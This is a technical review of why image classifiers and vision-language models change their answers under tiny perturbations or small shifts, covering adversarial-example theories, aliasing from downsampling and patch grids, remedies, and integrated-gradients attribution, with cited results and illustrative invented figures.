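This arithmetic comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. Their attack computes the slope of the training loss at each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, no other change of that size per pixel raises the loss more, and a step of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The same step made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. This suggests that the deeper network is also close to linear, because a single step in a straight line should work badly on a strongly curved one.

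Their training experiments also fit the arithmetic. Training on adversarial examples cut the error rate of that type of network on such examples to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size per pixel barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so the network learns little about that direction.

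Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that attacks work better when they take many small steps, recomputing the slope each time, than when they take a single step. If the network were linear, the slope would never change and the extra steps would gain nothing. So curvature matters to the strongest attacks, but a near-linear network can still be easy to attack. The bigger gap in the theory is that it doesn't explain why training gives the network steep slopes in directions that people ignore.

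### Useful patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) suggests that images contain faint patterns that predict the right label but that people don't use. Training only for accuracy does nothing to stop a network from relying on these patterns. If it does, an attacker can change its output by altering them in ways a person wouldn't notice.

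One experiment trains a network on labels that look wrong to a person. For example, an experimenter alters a picture of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat, labels it "cat", and trains a new network on many pictures made this way. The new network still classifies unaltered pictures correctly, according to the summary of this result in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025). The alterations must therefore contain something that also helps to recognise real cats.

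Salvatore and colleagues accept this evidence but doubt that it is a complete explanation. They measured how much images can vary while a network still confidently places them in one class. They generated many such images, each by adjusting random noise until the network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to the class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. Across 18 networks, the harder a network was to attack, the fewer dimensions its images varied in, though the figure was still about 250 for the most robust network. Robust networks therefore seem to differ from ordinary ones in far more than ignoring a few faint patterns.

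It is less clear that the high dimension causes the vulnerability. The search stops as soon as the network is confident, so if a network is easy to fool, the images barely move from the random noise they started as, and random noise varies in every dimension. A high count may therefore partly measure how easy the network is to fool. The results for CLIP, which matches images to captions, fit this explanation. The images found for CLIP varied in over 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and a caption of random letters gave about the same figure as "a photo of a bedroom".

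### Features that share directions

Superposition is an explanation based on how a network stores information. Many researchers think a network represents a feature, such as "striped" or "has wings", as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. A layer with 500 numbers has at most 500 directions at right angles to each other. For the network to represent more features than that, some directions must overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, which is called interference.

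If a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is its direction, with length 1, then reading off feature j gives

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all other features i

The first term is the feature itself and the rest is interference. In an ordinary image only a few features are active. Three features at full strength, each with an overlap of 0.05, add at most 0.15 of interference. But an attacker can add 0.5 by activating 100 such features at a strength of only 0.1 each, with signs chosen so that every contribution has the same direction. This is the same arithmetic as for pixels.

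In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input held separate evidence for several classes, and the network had to pick the class with the most. They could recompute the right answer after every change, so they never mistook a real change of class for a successful attack. When the network had to represent the evidence with fewer numbers than there were classes, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). With one number per class, the directions representing the classes no longer had to overlap, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Superposition is therefore enough to create vulnerability, at least in a small network.

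The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. For every class except the original and target, they compared how much an attack changed the class's score with how much the class's direction overlapped with the attack.

| Size of the narrow layer | Correlation | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
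| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The strongest correlation probably arises partly because a layer of only two numbers gives an attack few directions to choose from. With ten numbers, where the network is most accurate, overlap between classes explains little about the attack. The correlation also rose from 0.14 to 0.79 without a narrow layer, when heavier regularisation during training made the network use fewer dimensions. But these tests cover only the output layer. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they don't identify interfering features in earlier layers.

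Gorton and Lewis studied those earlier layers with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to rewrite internal vectors as sums of a few features. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. The SAEs also reconstructed the vectors of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But they can't control superposition directly in a real network, so they can't measure how much superposition contributes to its vulnerability.

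Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that making a network robust only sometimes reduces superposition, though it should do so if superposition were the main cause. They trained networks of different sizes to resist attacks and used SAEs to estimate how many features each network represents. The number of features fell by up to 60% on ten-class problems, but rose to as much as double on two-class problems. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number fell in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones.

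These results don't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis's, because their ResNet-18 had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks reduce the number of features. But a network can evidently become more robust while representing more features in the same space, so the amount of superposition can't be the whole explanation. How the features overlap may matter more, since Gorton and Lewis found that two small networks with the same amount of superposition could differ in robustness.

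These explanations are compatible. Near-linearity explains how tiny changes add up, useful but unnoticed patterns explain why the network responds to them, and overlapping features are one way the responses can spread. The question is even more open for VLMs. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several of these theories, along with large Jacobians, and investigates a less studied possibility, the directions that a network's internal layers amplify least.

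### Do ordinary changes fit the same account?

Theories of adversarial examples may not explain why a two-pixel shift flips an answer, because nobody chooses the shift to cause an error. The role of the margin is the part of those theories that applies best, since Rosenfeld and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between visual stability and confidence. Still, that correlation accounts for only about 58% of the variance (0.76²).

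A thin margin doesn't explain the butterfly flip, because the swings in probability are large. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, for example, the difference between the two logits has changed by 4.4.

Part of the reason may be that a two-pixel shift can be a large change in pixel values. In an extreme case, it turns a picture of black and white stripes, each two pixels wide, into its negative. For a more ordinary picture, suppose the shift changes a tenth of the 150,528 values by 0.3 each. This change has a length of about 37, compared with 1.52 for changing every value by 1/255.

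With the weights of 0.001 used above, a change of length 37 could move the score by about 14 in the worst direction, but would typically move it by only 0.04 in a random direction. To overcome a margin of 1.7, the change would need a cosine similarity of about 0.12 with the worst direction, compared with a typical 0.003 for a random direction. A shift changes pixels mainly along edges rather than at random, and image models rely heavily on edges, so a similarity of 0.12 seems possible. These numbers are invented and show only that an ordinary shift could cause a large effect.

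An investigator can check a real flip by comparing the predicted change with the actual one:

1. Compute the slope of the logit difference at the original image.
2. Multiply it by the pixel changes that the shift makes, and add up the results.
3. Compare the total with the measured change in the logit difference.

If the slope predicts a change of 4.0 and the measured change is 4.4, the first-order account explains the flip. If the slope predicts only 0.2, the network's output must curve sharply somewhere between the two images. Blending the original and shifted images in ten steps can show where. But a blend looks like a double exposure, which is unlike most training images, and Novak and colleagues found that their networks were steeper away from the training data. The blending itself may therefore cause a sudden jump halfway along.

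The account fits rewording least well. A new word replaces one vector with another, and a new sentence may have a different number of tokens, so there is no small δ to multiply by a slope. Confidence also matters less for rewording, accounting for only about 8% of the variance in stability. Aliasing offers a more specific explanation for image shifts. Networks sample an image at fixed intervals, so a small shift can cause a large change in the internal vectors.

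## How downsampling and patch grids make outputs depend on position

Suppose one row of values inside a network is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the next step keeps every second value, starting with the first. It keeps 0, 0, 0. If the image moves by one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the same step keeps 1, 1, 1. Averaging each value with its right-hand neighbour first (and the last value with the first) makes the two results the same. Every average is 0.5, so the step keeps 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 in both cases, but the averaging also removes the alternating pattern.

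### Why convolution tolerates shifts and downsampling does not

A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position, so if its input shifts by one pixel, its output shifts by one pixel and is otherwise the same. This property is called shift equivariance. Many convolutional neural networks (CNNs) end by averaging over all positions, and moving values around doesn't change their average. Apart from effects at the image's edges, a network made only of convolutions and a final average would therefore be shift-invariant, meaning its answer would not depend on where the object is.

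Downsampling makes a network's output depend on position. Networks downsample to save computation and to let later layers cover a larger area of the image. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every second value in each direction. Shifting the input by two pixels moves the kept values by one place, but shifting it by one pixel selects different values. Strides multiply across layers, and Azulay and Weiss put the combined factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a widely used CNN. Its design therefore guarantees the same answer for only one in 3,600 (60²) shifts.

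According to the sampling theorem, downsampling preserves a repeating pattern only if it keeps more than two samples per cycle. The row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 repeats every two pixels, so a stride of 2 keeps only one sample per cycle. With too few samples, a fine pattern turns into a coarser one that was not in the original, which is called aliasing. Aliasing is why wheels in films can seem to turn backwards, and why the stripes became all zeros or all ones.

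If a layer's output is smooth enough for the stride, the individual values it keeps still change when the image shifts, but Azulay and Weiss prove that their average does not. A detector that responds only when an eye is exactly at its centre is not smooth enough. With a stride of 2, the network keeps the detector's response when the eye is on an even pixel and loses it when the eye is on an odd one. A detector with a broad enough response would give the same average in both cases.

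Even without downsampling, convolution is only equivariant to shifts by whole pixels, and real camera movements rarely shift an image by a whole number of pixels. *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2022) gives the example of an edge that a camera records as 0, 0, 1, 1. Moving the edge by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.5, 1. The paper's edge detector doubles the difference between neighbouring pixels, subtracts 1, and replaces negative results with zero. It outputs 1 at the original edge but 0 at the moved one.

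### One-pixel shifts in trained networks

To measure the effect, Azulay and Weiss tested six trained CNNs on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, using four kinds of one-pixel change. First, they moved a random crop diagonally. Second, they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black canvas, and moved it. Third, they repeated this with the black area filled in with nearby colours. Fourth, they kept the shrunken photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

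The results depended on the kind of change and on the network. In two versions of the CNN ResNet50 from different software libraries, moving the crop changed the top answer for 6% and 14% of photographs. Moving the shrunken photograph on a black background changed it for 20% and 29%. The probability of the original answer changed by 4 to 9 percentage points on average, but this average doesn't show how many of the changed answers were near-ties.

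Azulay and Weiss also trained a classifier on the output of each intermediate layer. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of answers from classifiers on early layers, and the rate rose with depth, as expected if each downsampling step adds to the sensitivity to shifts.

All of these networks had trained on random crops, a form of data augmentation that made them as likely to receive a photograph as a copy shifted by one pixel. Their answers still changed with shifts because training only rewards correct answers on the training photographs, which don't vary enough in the position and size of their subjects. Nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the face. A network can learn to give stable answers for these without becoming stable for a small terrier in a corner.

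Two results support this explanation. A one-pixel change flipped about 10% of answers when the shrunken photograph nearly filled the canvas, compared with about 30% when the photograph was 100 pixels wide. Among ordinary crops, the flip rate was close to zero for photographs that closely resembled training photographs and close to 30% for those that resembled them least. Familiar photographs probably also have wider margins, which would make their answers more stable, but similarity to the training photographs seemed to predict stability better than confidence did.

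Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, found the same limit in another way. They trained a network on randomly shifted CIFAR-10 photographs. It gave the same answer to a test photograph and its shifted copy 97.8% of the time, but only 84.9% when the photographs were upside down.

### Blurring before downsampling

Removing all downsampling solves the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained a small CNN without downsampling on CIFAR-10, and shifts never changed its answers, while its accuracy stayed at about 80%. But every layer then has to process the image at full resolution, which takes too much computation for large images.

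A remedy that takes less computation is to blur before discarding values, as in the opening example. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) applied this to max-pooling, a common form of downsampling that keeps the largest value in each small block. Max-pooling is equivalent to taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second result. Zhang adds a blur between these two steps. For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ordinary max-pooling gives 0, 1, 0, 1, or 1, 1, 1, 1 after a one-pixel shift. With the blur, the results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. They still differ, but both now average 0.75.

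On ImageNet, the strongest blur raised the share of shifted image pairs with matching answers by 2.1 percentage points for ResNet50, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. Accuracy also improved by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the blur, even though blurring removes information.

Blurring doesn't guarantee stability, because the next layer can undo its effect. In an example adapted from Azulay and Weiss, blurring and downsampling a single bright pixel gives 0, 4, 4, 0 at one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 at the next. Both rows add up to 8. If the next layer subtracts 5 from each value and replaces negative results with zero, the first row becomes all zeros and the second becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, so the totals no longer match. In their tests of Zhang's networks, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of answers for shrunken photographs.

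### Choosing which values to keep

Chaman and Dokmanić choose which values to keep based on the signal itself. With a stride of 2, the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 can be reduced to either 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1, and their method keeps the candidate with the larger sum of squares. A one-pixel shift only swaps the order of the candidates, so the method still keeps 1, 1, 1. An image has four candidates, and the method chooses among them in the same way. Because the shift changes only the position of the kept values, later layers have no differences in value to magnify.

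"Truly Shift-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks" compares a downsampling method called adaptive polyphase sampling with blurring in ResNet-18, using cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels on ImageNet and no shifted images in training. The standard network gave the same answer for two shifted copies of an image 80.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the network with the strongest blur and 100% for the one with adaptive polyphase sampling. Accuracy was 64.9% for the standard network and 67.1% with adaptive polyphase sampling. The method's design guarantees matching answers under cyclic shifts, even before training.

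But the guarantee covers only cyclic shifts by whole pixels. When Chaman and Dokmanić instead padded CIFAR-10 images with black and shifted the crops, the share of matching answers fell to between 92.5% and 95.2%, depending on the network. For the standard versions, it was 88.9% to 91.4%. Pixels that enter or leave at the edge change the input values, not just their positions, and the layers spread the difference across the image.

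### How a shift changes every patch

A vision transformer does most of its downsampling in one step, when it turns patches into vectors. This step is mathematically a convolution whose stride equals the patch width, which is 14 pixels in Qwen2.5-VL. Each pixel's weights depend on its place within the patch. After a two-pixel shift, every patch loses 28 of its 196 pixels to one neighbour and gains 28 from the other, and the remaining 168 are multiplied by different weights. All the vectors therefore change, even those for patches far from the butterflies, except in areas of plain colour.

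Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, prove that when patches are L pixels wide, cyclically shifting a row of pixels produces only L different sets of patch vectors, because a shift by L pixels brings back the original set, moved along by one place. For an image split into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, there are 196 sets.

Later parts of the network can also make outputs depend on position. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Soselia and colleagues, 2023) reports that attention across the whole image is equivariant, but attention within fixed windows and the usual ways of encoding position are not. In Qwen2.5-VL, a 14-pixel shift therefore preserves the patches but regroups them. The shift must be 28 pixels to preserve the connector's 2-by-2 blocks of patches, and 112 pixels to preserve full 8-by-8 windows.

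How objects line up with the patch grid affects what a network can recover from them, and the best alignment depends on the question. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew grids of coloured cells and trained a probe to read the colours from the vision encoders of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, which had 16-pixel patches. The probe was more accurate for cells that lay inside one patch than for cells split between patches. However, in *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) found that VLMs miscount a grid's cells more often when its lines fall exactly between patches, because no single patch then contains an edge.

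### Remedies for vision transformers

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues extend input-dependent sampling to transformers. Their network tries every offset of the patch grid, keeps the one with the highest score, and chooses the attention windows in a similar way. This again guarantees stability only for cyclic shifts by whole pixels.

In October 2025, Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, extended stability to shifts by fractions of a pixel. They changed a transformer called XCiT in several ways:

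- The network downsamples in several small steps, with a filter before each to remove detail too fine for the next stride. A single filter strong enough for a 16-pixel stride would remove most of the detail in the image.
- It computes each nonlinear function at a higher resolution, then filters the result before returning to the original resolution.
- It has no position encoding, and its attention compares channels (the separate numbers in each patch's vector) instead of positions. Each comparison multiplies two channels and adds up the products over the whole image. A shift moves both channels together, so the total stays the same.

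The third change needed little new work because XCiT already compares channels. The table compares three versions of the larger network tested, using cyclic shifts of ImageNet images.

| Version | Accuracy | Same answer, whole-pixel shift | Same answer, half-pixel shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Grid chosen from the signal | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
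| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version is nearly stable under both kinds of shift, but exact stability isn't guaranteed because its nonlinear functions still cause slight aliasing. Replacing them with polynomials would remove the aliasing, but accuracy fell significantly when Michaeli and Soudry tried it. The alias-free version also kept more of its accuracy than the other networks under crop shifts of up to six pixels. It takes about seven times as long to train as the standard version, which would be a serious obstacle for encoders as large as those in current VLMs.

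### Realistic shifts defeat both scale and design

Shifman and Weiss tested whether training on enough data makes a network stable, and whether building in stability to cyclic shifts is enough. To test the effect of data, they used OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2, a large image encoder trained without labels. To test built-in stability, they used AFC, an alias-free CNN whose answers cannot change under cyclic shifts. They used crop shifts rather than cyclic shifts in all their tests.

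They checked whether the label changed and whether the network's internal vector kept the same nearest neighbour among 1,300 images of the same class. For each check, they measured how often a random shift caused a change (the flip rate) and how often the worst available shift did (the vulnerability). The table gives the percentage that changed after a one-pixel shift. Its last row shows DINOv2 with their remedy.

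| Network | Label, random | Label, worst | Neighbour, random | Neighbour, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 24.0 | 53.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 18.0 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| AFC | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.2 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

The paper's headline figures, about 40% for the large models and 11% for AFC (10.2% in the detailed results), count changes in the nearest neighbour under the worst shift, and are much higher than the share of labels that changed. OpenCLIP's labels were no steadier than those of ResNet50, an ordinary CNN trained only on ImageNet, so scale alone doesn't solve the problem. AFC was the steadiest unmodified network, which suggests that removing aliasing helps with realistic shifts even though the guarantee no longer applies.

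The nearest-neighbour test is strict because all 1,300 images show the same kind of object, and a tiny change in the vector can swap the order of two that are almost equally similar to the original. So a VLM built on DINOv2 would not necessarily change 38% of its answers. But the label test may be too lenient for VLMs, because "butterfly" remains the right label whether the picture shows one butterfly or two.

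### Selecting a crop

Shifman and Weiss's remedy needs no retraining. It scores every possible crop of a given size, using only the pixels inside the crop, and passes the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a small shift, the image still contains nearly all the same crops at new positions, so the highest-scoring one is usually the same. The score only has to choose consistently and doesn't have to find the object, so it can even be computed by multiplying the pixels by fixed random weights and taking the remainder after a division.

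The method fails when the winning crop leaves the image or a better one enters. If the image is n pixels wide, the crop is k pixels wide and the shift is at most Δ, the chance that every shift leaves the choice unchanged is at least

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

This assumes that the winner is equally likely to be at any position. With n = 224 and k = 140, the guarantee is 91% for one-pixel shifts and 42% for nine-pixel shifts. Actual stability is higher because networks often give the same answer to different crops.

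DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4% or 82.7%, depending on the score. ConvNeXt-T, a smaller CNN, lost more, about five points. A variant that lets crops wrap round the edges guarantees complete stability under cyclic shifts, and DINOv2's accuracy with this variant was 83.9%.

The method suits photographs of one object better than questions about a whole scene. A 140-pixel crop discards 61% of a 224-pixel image and could easily cut out one of the two butterflies. A VLM could use much larger crops, but that would weaken the guarantee. With only 14 possible positions in each direction, the formula gives 56% for a one-pixel shift.

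### Averaging over grid positions

Another option is to run the network with the patch grid in several positions and average the results. Ercan (2026) tested this in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*. The method runs an unmodified network four times, shifting the image by zero or half a patch along each axis, then realigns the outputs and averages their logits.

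Ercan tested tasks that need an output for each part of the image, such as labelling every pixel of a street scene. The usual score for this task, mIoU, measures how well the predicted regions overlap the correct ones. In five comparisons, averaging raised mIoU by 0.76 to 1.39 points out of 100. Averaging also reduced errors in estimating depth and improved the matching of points between images.

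Some of the gain comes from averaging itself. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, one run scored 52.90 and four runs with ordinary whole-pixel shifts scored 53.22. Four runs with grid positions spaced evenly across a patch scored 53.53, only 0.31 points more. Going from one run to four raised the time per image from 21 to 88 milliseconds, and using 16 positions instead of four added 0.05 points. When Ercan averaged the patch vectors before the transformer instead of the outputs after it, the score in another test fell from 51.94 to 44.48.

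These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show how many individual answers became stable. A VLM could average the logits for "yes" and "no" in the same way, but averaging over four positions can't guarantee a stable answer. With 14-pixel patches, a cyclic shift of seven pixels produces the same four sets of patches, but a two-pixel shift produces four new ones.

### Testing for a patch-grid effect

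If the patch grid caused a flip, the margin should rise and fall as the image shifts, repeating every patch width. Zhang found a similar pattern inside a CNN, with a period that doubled after each downsampling step. Shifman and Weiss saw DINOv2's probabilities oscillate as they moved the crop, and attributed this to the model splitting the image into separate patches.

In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) tested three vision-language models on adversarially altered images. Most small cyclic shifts of the images restored much of the lost accuracy, but shifts of one or two patch widths restored much less. A shift by a whole patch keeps the adversarial pattern lined up with the same weights, so the attack still works. On unaltered images, accuracy stayed fairly steady at every shift, but steady accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, so an investigator should record the margin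 for each image.

The test has four steps:

1. Resize the image to the size that the model uses, so that the software won't resize it again. If the software halved the image after the shift, a 14-pixel patch would cover 28 of the original pixels and the pattern would repeat every 28.
2. Shift the image cyclically by one pixel at a time, across one patch width and then at least one more. For Qwen2.5-VL, it's worth continuing to 56 pixels because of the connector's 28-pixel blocks.
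3. Record the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" at each shift.
4. Compare shifts that are one patch width apart with shifts that are not.

Here are some invented results for the butterfly picture.

| Shift in pixels | 0 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 28 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" minus "no" | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | −1.2 |

Increasing the shift from 0 to 2 pixels changes the difference by 3.0, but its values at shifts 14 pixels apart never differ by more than 0.2. This suggests that the patch grid causes the change. If the values matched only at shifts 28 pixels apart, the connector's grouping would be a more likely cause. If they drifted steadily without repeating, that would suggest that the model responds to the butterflies' position in the frame or to the strip of scenery on the wrong side.

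Two checks make the result more reliable. Repeating the sweep with crops from a wider photograph removes the wrapped strip. Enlarging the picture by about 10% before the sweep tests whether the repetition comes from a pattern in the picture, such as a striped background or evenly spaced lines of text. The repeat length would grow by about 10% if such a pattern caused it, but would stay at 14 pixels if the patch grid did.

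## Attributing a changed answer to parts of the input

Attribution can help identify which part of the picture changed the answer. A sweep of shifts can't do this, though it can show that the patch grid contributes to a flip. For the butterfly picture, attribution might trace the loss of the "yes" answer to the second butterfly, the flower, or the strip of scenery on the wrong side.

### Which score to attribute

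An attribution method divides a single number among the parts of the input. Using the logit of the model's answer as that number can mislead, because a classifier's decision depends on the differences between its scores, as Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. Suppose that brightening the sky raises the logits of "yes" and "no" by 2 each. A map of the "yes" logit would highlight the sky, although brightening it had no effect on the answer.

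To explain a flip from "yes" to "no", the number to use is therefore

g(x) = z_yes(x) − z_no(x)

With more than two options, g is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer that replaced it. In the earlier invented example, g fell by 3.0, and an attribution map of the "yes" logit alone would account for only half of that fall. Logits are again a better choice than probabilities.

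For a VLM that answers in one word, the relevant logits are those at the first token of the answer. If the model reasons at length first, it makes more sense to start at the first token where the original and changed outputs differ, and to compare the logits of the two tokens that appear there.

### Gradients and occlusion

The simplest map gives each input value its gradient, ∂g/∂x_i, which is the rate at which g changes as that value changes. These gradients are one row of the Jacobian minus another. Software can compute all of them in a single backward pass through the network and display them as a heat map, or saliency map. There are several common variants:

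- Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the input value.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at each ReLU unit on the way back.
- GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by its average gradient, adds them up, and keeps the positive part. The result is coarser.

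A gradient describes only the effect of tiny input changes, so it can miss the effect of larger ones. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Occlusion measures a larger change directly. The investigator replaces one part P of the input and records how far the score falls:

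O_P = g(x) − g(x with P replaced)

This method needs only the model's scores, not access to its internals, but it takes one run per part. Covering each 28-by-28-pixel block of the earlier 640-by-480 photograph would take 391 runs of Qwen2.5-VL. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that the score may fall simply because the altered picture looks strange, which is also a problem with blank images.

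For explaining a flip, the perturbed image provides a more natural replacement. The investigator can copy one region at a time from it into the original and measure how much g changes. After a two-pixel shift, each copied region leaves only a slight seam. But the regions' effects may not add up to the whole change, because one region's effect can depend on what is in the others.

### Integrated gradients between the two inputs

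Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, follows the gradient along a straight line between two inputs. They start from a baseline that contains no evidence, such as a black image, and end at the image they want to explain. To explain a flip, the line can instead run from the original input x to its perturbed version x′. The share of input value i is then

IG_i = (x′_i − x_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂x_i (x + α(x′ − x)) dα

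Here α runs from 0 at the original input to 1 at the perturbed input, and the integral is the average gradient along the path between them. Each input value's share is therefore the change in that value multiplied by the average gradient with respect to it.

The shares add up exactly to g(x′) − g(x), a property called completeness. At each point on the line, g changes at a rate equal to the sum of (x′_i − x_i) × ∂g/∂x_i over all the input values. Integrating that rate along the line gives the total change in g, and IG_i is the part that comes from value i.

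A function with two inputs shows how the methods differ. Let f = max(0, a + b − 1). Moving from (0.4, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.7) raises the output from 0 to 0.3. At the starting point, a + b is 0.9, so the function is flat and both gradients are zero. At a fraction α of the way along the line between the two points, a + b − 1 equals −0.1 + 0.4α, which becomes positive at α = 0.25. The gradient for each input is therefore 0 for the first quarter of the line and 1 for the rest, and averages 0.75. Each input changed by 0.2, so each receives an attribution of 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15.

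| Method | Share of a | Share of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the start × change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the end × change | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Changing one input from the start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Restoring one input from the end | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

The gradient at the starting input explains none of the change of 0.3. Both versions of occlusion give the wrong total because the effect of a depends on b. Only the integrated gradients attributions add up to the actual change.

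A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. In this example, three points give a total of 0.4, ten give 0.32, and twenty give 0.30. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true change, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the shares with the actual change in the output, and adding points if the two differ.

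### An exact split is not the only possible split

Other paths between the same two inputs also give shares that add up to 0.3. If a changes first, a receives 0.1 and b receives 0.2. If b changes first, a receives 0.2 and b receives 0.1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several sets of requirements that lead to the same method, but notes that each proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

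The Shapley value is another defensible way to split the change. It changes the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect over every possible order. In the example above it also gives 0.15 each, but the two methods can disagree. For example, f = min(a, b) increases by 1 when the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to a, because a is the smaller value all along the straight line between those points. The Shapley value attributes 0.5 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the methods somewhat subjective. They prefer integrated gradients partly because the number of orders is enormous for an image.

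The choice of baseline matters more in practice. The method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel always gets zero, even if the model relies on it. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) shows photographs of dogs in which black and white baselines highlight different parts of the scene. Using the original image as the baseline removes this choice and correctly assigns none of the change in the answer to pixels that stayed the same.

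Sundararajan and colleagues warn against using an adversarial example as the baseline, because the map may then show features of the adversarial change. That is a problem when explaining why a model recognised an elephant, but not when explaining why its answer flipped, since the investigator then wants to understand the change. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta use the nearest adversarial example they can find as the baseline. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, their method placed 54% of the attribution inside the box around the labelled object, compared with 50% for ordinary integrated gradients. The gain is small, and the box is only a rough guide to what a network should use.

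For the butterfly picture, the investigator can add up the shares within each region. These invented totals account for a fall of 3.0 in g:

| Region | Share of the change in g |
|---|---|
| Second butterfly | −1.9 |
| First butterfly | −0.4 |
| Flower | −0.5 |
| Wrapped strip | −0.1 |
| Everything else | −0.1 |

Occlusion is a useful check on such a result. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tests attributions for VLMs by ranking the image and question tokens, dividing them into up to 20 groups, and deleting the highest-ranked groups first. If the ranking is good, the model's response should weaken quickly. A second test starts from the fully altered input and restores the groups in the same order, which should bring the response back quickly. For a flip, the investigator can copy regions from the shifted image into the original in order of their shares. If copying the second butterfly alone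 turns "yes" into "no", while copying other regions of the same size does not, the map probably marks the right region.

The straight line passes through blends of the two images, so if the network behaves oddly on those blends, the shares reflect that. The method also needs the pixels or tokens in the two versions to match up, which padding and many rewordings prevent. It therefore suits shifts, noise and changes in brightness better than paraphrases.

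### Maps that change when the answer does not

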